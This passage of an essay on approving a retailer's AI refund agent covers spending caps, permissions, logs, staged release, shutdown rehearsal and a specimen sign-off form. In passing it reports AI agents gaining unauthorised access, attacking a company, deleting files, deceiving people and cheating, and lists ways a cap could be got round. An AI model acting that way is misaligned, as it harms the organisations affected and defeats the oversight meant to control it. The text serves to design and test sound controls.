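*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the principle further by proposing an operating system that assumes an attacker may already control the agent. The agent must declare in advance which data and actions it needs, and the system gives it no means of doing anything else. A separate gateway holds the passwords, so the agent never sees them, and a person confirms risky steps such as transferring funds. The paper also lists what anyone relying on the design has to trust, including the hardware, the encryption and whoever approves the declarations. In the retailer's case, the manager has to trust the contractor who set the agent's permissions.

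Zhao and colleagues also warn that permitted actions can combine into a harmful one. The refund agent needs to read order records and write to customers. Together, those permissions let it send one customer's address to another.

#### The daily cap

The contractor could set a £5,000 daily cap on refunds for which the warehouse hasn't scanned a returned parcel, such as those for goods that never arrived. This would also cover the four hundred orders that nobody returned. If the cap holds, the retailer can't lose more than £5,000 a day through such refunds, whatever the agent does. Most refunds follow a scan, so the cap wouldn't affect them. If it applied to all 2,000 refunds a day, and the average refund is £30, it would stop legitimate payments within a couple of hours.

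A £5,000 daily cap still allows a loss of £105,000 if nobody checks for three weeks, so the payment system should alert someone whenever the cap blocks a refund. If the cap resets at midnight, £10,000 can also go out within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. Applying the cap to every rolling 24-hour period avoids this.

To test the cap, the manager can ask the contractor to set it to £50 on a test copy and then pay refunds until the system refuses. They should also try to get round the cap, for instance by sending two refunds at the same time, issuing a gift card instead, or using the agent's login to raise the limit.

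Testing a limit matters because it can be missing while everyone believes it is there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. Trying to open a web page from inside the test environment would probably have revealed the mistake in seconds.

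A control may also cover only some of the ways an agent can misbehave. *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* describes an experiment at the company Cogent in which Dang told five models to cheat and applied one fixed rule whenever they used a tool. Successful cheats fell by about 79%. The refund cap can stop a larger share of violations because the payment system only has to add up amounts, whereas cheating takes many forms.

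#### Other limits

| Limit | How the manager can check it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Use the agent's login to try forbidden actions, such as editing an order | Permitted actions combine into a harmful one |
| Spending cap | Lower it on a test copy and pay refunds until the system refuses | The agent gives money away by another route |
| Reversible actions | Start a refund and cancel it before the money leaves | Nobody looks in time |
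| Logs | Pick ten refunds from the bank's records and find each one in the log | Nobody reads them |
| Staged release | Count how many complaints reach the agent each day | Some faults appear only at full volume |
| Shutdown | Order one without warning and time it | The person who can do it is asleep |

Refunds are easier to reverse if the payment system holds them for a day, although honest customers then wait longer. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter safeguards for actions that nobody can undo, including emails to people outside the organisation. The manager could let the agent email only the customer who complained and save any other message as a draft.

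Logs help people notice harm sooner, though they don't prevent it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents exceeded their instructions or deceived people, contains none in which an agent effectively erased the evidence or disabled a monitor. It concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But somebody has to read the logs, and there may be too much to read. When the evaluation group METR (2026) investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it had over a thousand very long transcripts and had to rely heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. The records were also missing a small part of what had happened.

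The retailer's logs are much simpler. If 1% of refunds are wrong and a colleague checks 50 at random each day, she has about a 40% chance of finding a wrong one in a day and a 97% chance within a week.

Staged release limits early losses and improves the evidence. For the first week, the agent could handle only 100 complaints a day while a colleague checks every decision, which takes about five hours a day. If all 700 decisions are right, the upper bound on the error rate falls to about 0.4%. This figure doesn't depend on the quality of a test's design, because the complaints come from real customers, but a week's complaints won't reveal problems that appear only at Christmas.

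A rehearsed shutdown should cut off the agent's access to the payment system, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it. Knight Capital, which had no procedure for such an incident, kept trading for about 45 minutes. Without a cap, a refund agent that paid out £200 every second for that long would lose the retailer £540,000. The rehearsal should also settle who can be reached on a Sunday night and who will answer customers whose complaints the agent leaves unfinished.

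### Harms that no cap covers

Many of the worst things an agent can do don't involve a payment. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. About 17% involve destructive actions such as deleting files, 7% unauthorised access and 2% unauthorised messages. The reports show the kinds of harm that a manager who thinks only about money would miss, but not how often they happen, because nobody has verified the reports and an AI categorised them.

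Permissions can prevent some of these harms. An agent can't delete records if its login doesn't permit deletion, and it can't email a customer's employer if it can write only to the customer who complained. But it could still give that customer information about someone else, or promise her a refund that the returns policy doesn't allow.

Refusing valid claims is the hardest harm to limit, because refusing some claims is part of the agent's job. A refusal involves no payment, so a spending cap can't prevent it and a check of issued refunds won't reveal it. The colleague who samples refunds should also sample refusals.

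Suppose the agent refuses 10% of valid claims from customers who write fluent English and 15% from those who don't. A check of 50 refusals might well miss the difference. A reviewer would need about 700 valid claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is possible after launch, when 2,000 complaints arrive every day. Before launch, the manager can promise to have this review done in the first month, but she can't predict the result.

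### Whose evidence a claim rests on

The Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) states that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that their agents will always behave as intended. A retailer's manager can't guarantee this if the people who trained the model can't. But she can support many narrower claims with what she has seen or what others have told her.

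| The manager can check it herself | She has to rely on others | Nobody can support it before launch |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system refused a £201 refund on Tuesday | The agent has no other way to send money | The agent will never pay an invalid claim |
| The agent's login could not edit an order | The supplier tested the model for fraud | Fewer than 1 refund in 100,000 will be wrong |
| The engineer on call stopped the agent in four minutes | Colleagues judged all 300 test decisions correct | The agent will behave in use exactly as it did in tests |
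| A colleague has time in her schedule to check 50 refunds a day | The supplier will announce every change to the model | No message from a customer can mislead it |

With more time or skill, she could move some claims that she takes from others to the left-hand column. She could learn to look for other payment routes herself, or read all 300 conversations in about two working days. The right-hand column may also change, since months of real use could provide evidence for a much lower failure rate.

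A signer who relies on other people's reviews should ask how much the reviewers saw and whether anyone could have stopped them from reporting it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) answer both questions at the start of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they wrote for METR. They based the review solely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Their openness makes the review more useful, but a reader still can't treat it as an independent test of the model.

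### A specimen attestation

The form that the manager received on Wednesday read "Approved for use from Monday". Here is one that she could sign truthfully, if she and her colleagues had done the work it describes:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Scope | "I approve the refund agent, on the model version named below, to answer complaints in English from Monday. It may read orders, pay refunds of up to £200 and write to the customer who complained. In the first week it will handle 100 complaints a day, and a colleague will check every decision." |
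| What I checked | "On Tuesday I saw the payment system refuse a £201 refund. On a test copy, I saw it stop refunds without a warehouse scan once they reached the cap. I used the agent's login to try to email an outside address, and the system blocked it. The engineer on call cut off the agent's payments four minutes after I phoned." |
| What others told me | "The contractor states in writing that the agent cannot send money any other way. My team ran 300 conversations drawn at random from last year's complaints and found no wrong decisions. If real complaints are similar, up to 1% of decisions could still be wrong, or 20 a day at full volume." |
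| Known gaps | "Nobody has tested the agent against a skilled fraudster. It may refuse valid claims, reveal information to the wrong customer, or behave differently in use than in tests. The payment limits do not prevent any of this." |
| Accepted loss | "The finance director has accepted a possible loss of £5,000 a day on refunds without a scan, and has signed below." |
| Expiry | "This approval ends after 90 days. The payment system will then block the agent automatically." |
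| Renewal | "The agent must stop until I sign again if the supplier changes the model, if anyone adds a tool or raises a limit, if the returns policy changes, or if a week's sample of 350 refunds contains more than seven errors." |

If 1% of refunds are wrong, a sample of 350 should contain three or four errors. More than seven would occur by chance in only about 3% of weeks, so the last trigger should rarely stop a sound agent.

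The form would help establish who is responsible after a failure. Suppose the agent emails a customer's employer. The manager wrote that the system had blocked such a message, so an investigator can check Tuesday's records for the attempt. If she never made it, she signed a false statement and should answer for it. If she did, and the contractor changed the permissions a month later without telling her, the investigator should question the contractor.

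The signer warned the company that the agent might refuse too many valid claims. If it does, she would still have to explain why she thought the launch was reasonable, but nobody could say she had hidden the risk. The company should also give customers an easy way to have a person review a refusal.

The signer may not be able to complete the form by Monday, because she can't write that she saw the cap work if the contractor hasn't built it. She can show her boss exactly which sentence would be false, and that reason for not signing is easier to defend than a general feeling that the agent isn't ready.

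### The risk of paper compliance

People may learn to fill in such a form without thinking. A company could copy the same text for two hundred agents, and managers could choose controls that are easy to test instead of ones that protect anybody. Knight's superficial reviews and Merrill Lynch's far too high trading limits give good reason to worry.

A manager can also attest to an agent's behaviour without doing any work. She can write "The agent will pay only valid claims", and nobody can test that on the day she signs. If a statement about a control is false, however, someone can find out before a customer is harmed.

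Irrelevant controls are harder to deal with than false statements. One remedy is to start the form with a list of possible harms, written by someone other than the manager, and require her to write down what limits each one. "Nothing" should be an acceptable answer. If she writes "Nothing" beside "The agent reveals a customer's address", the company at least has to decide whether to launch anyway. This won't catch a harm that nobody thought of, and a hospital's safety case has the same limit.

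Surprise checks can discourage false statements. An internal auditor who doesn't report to the manager could pick a form at random and try a £201 refund, which takes a few minutes. If a tenth of the company's forms made a false claim about a cap, retesting 30 caps would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one false claim. The rule of three is more reliable here than it was for the agent, because a simple cap doesn't behave differently when someone is testing it. Repeating the checks during the year would also catch caps that somebody has since changed, and would provide some of the continuing assurance that the Mills Review called for.

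The company has to give the manager and the auditor time for all this. The checks on the specimen form would take the manager perhaps a day, and her team would need at least two more days to judge the 300 conversations. If she has two hundred agents to approve, she can't do that for each of them every 90 days. The company could save her time by giving low-risk agents a standard, pre-tested set of permissions and keeping the full form for agents that can move money, delete records or write to customers. If it asks her to sign all two hundred full forms anyway, she will sign them without doing the checks, however well they are worded.
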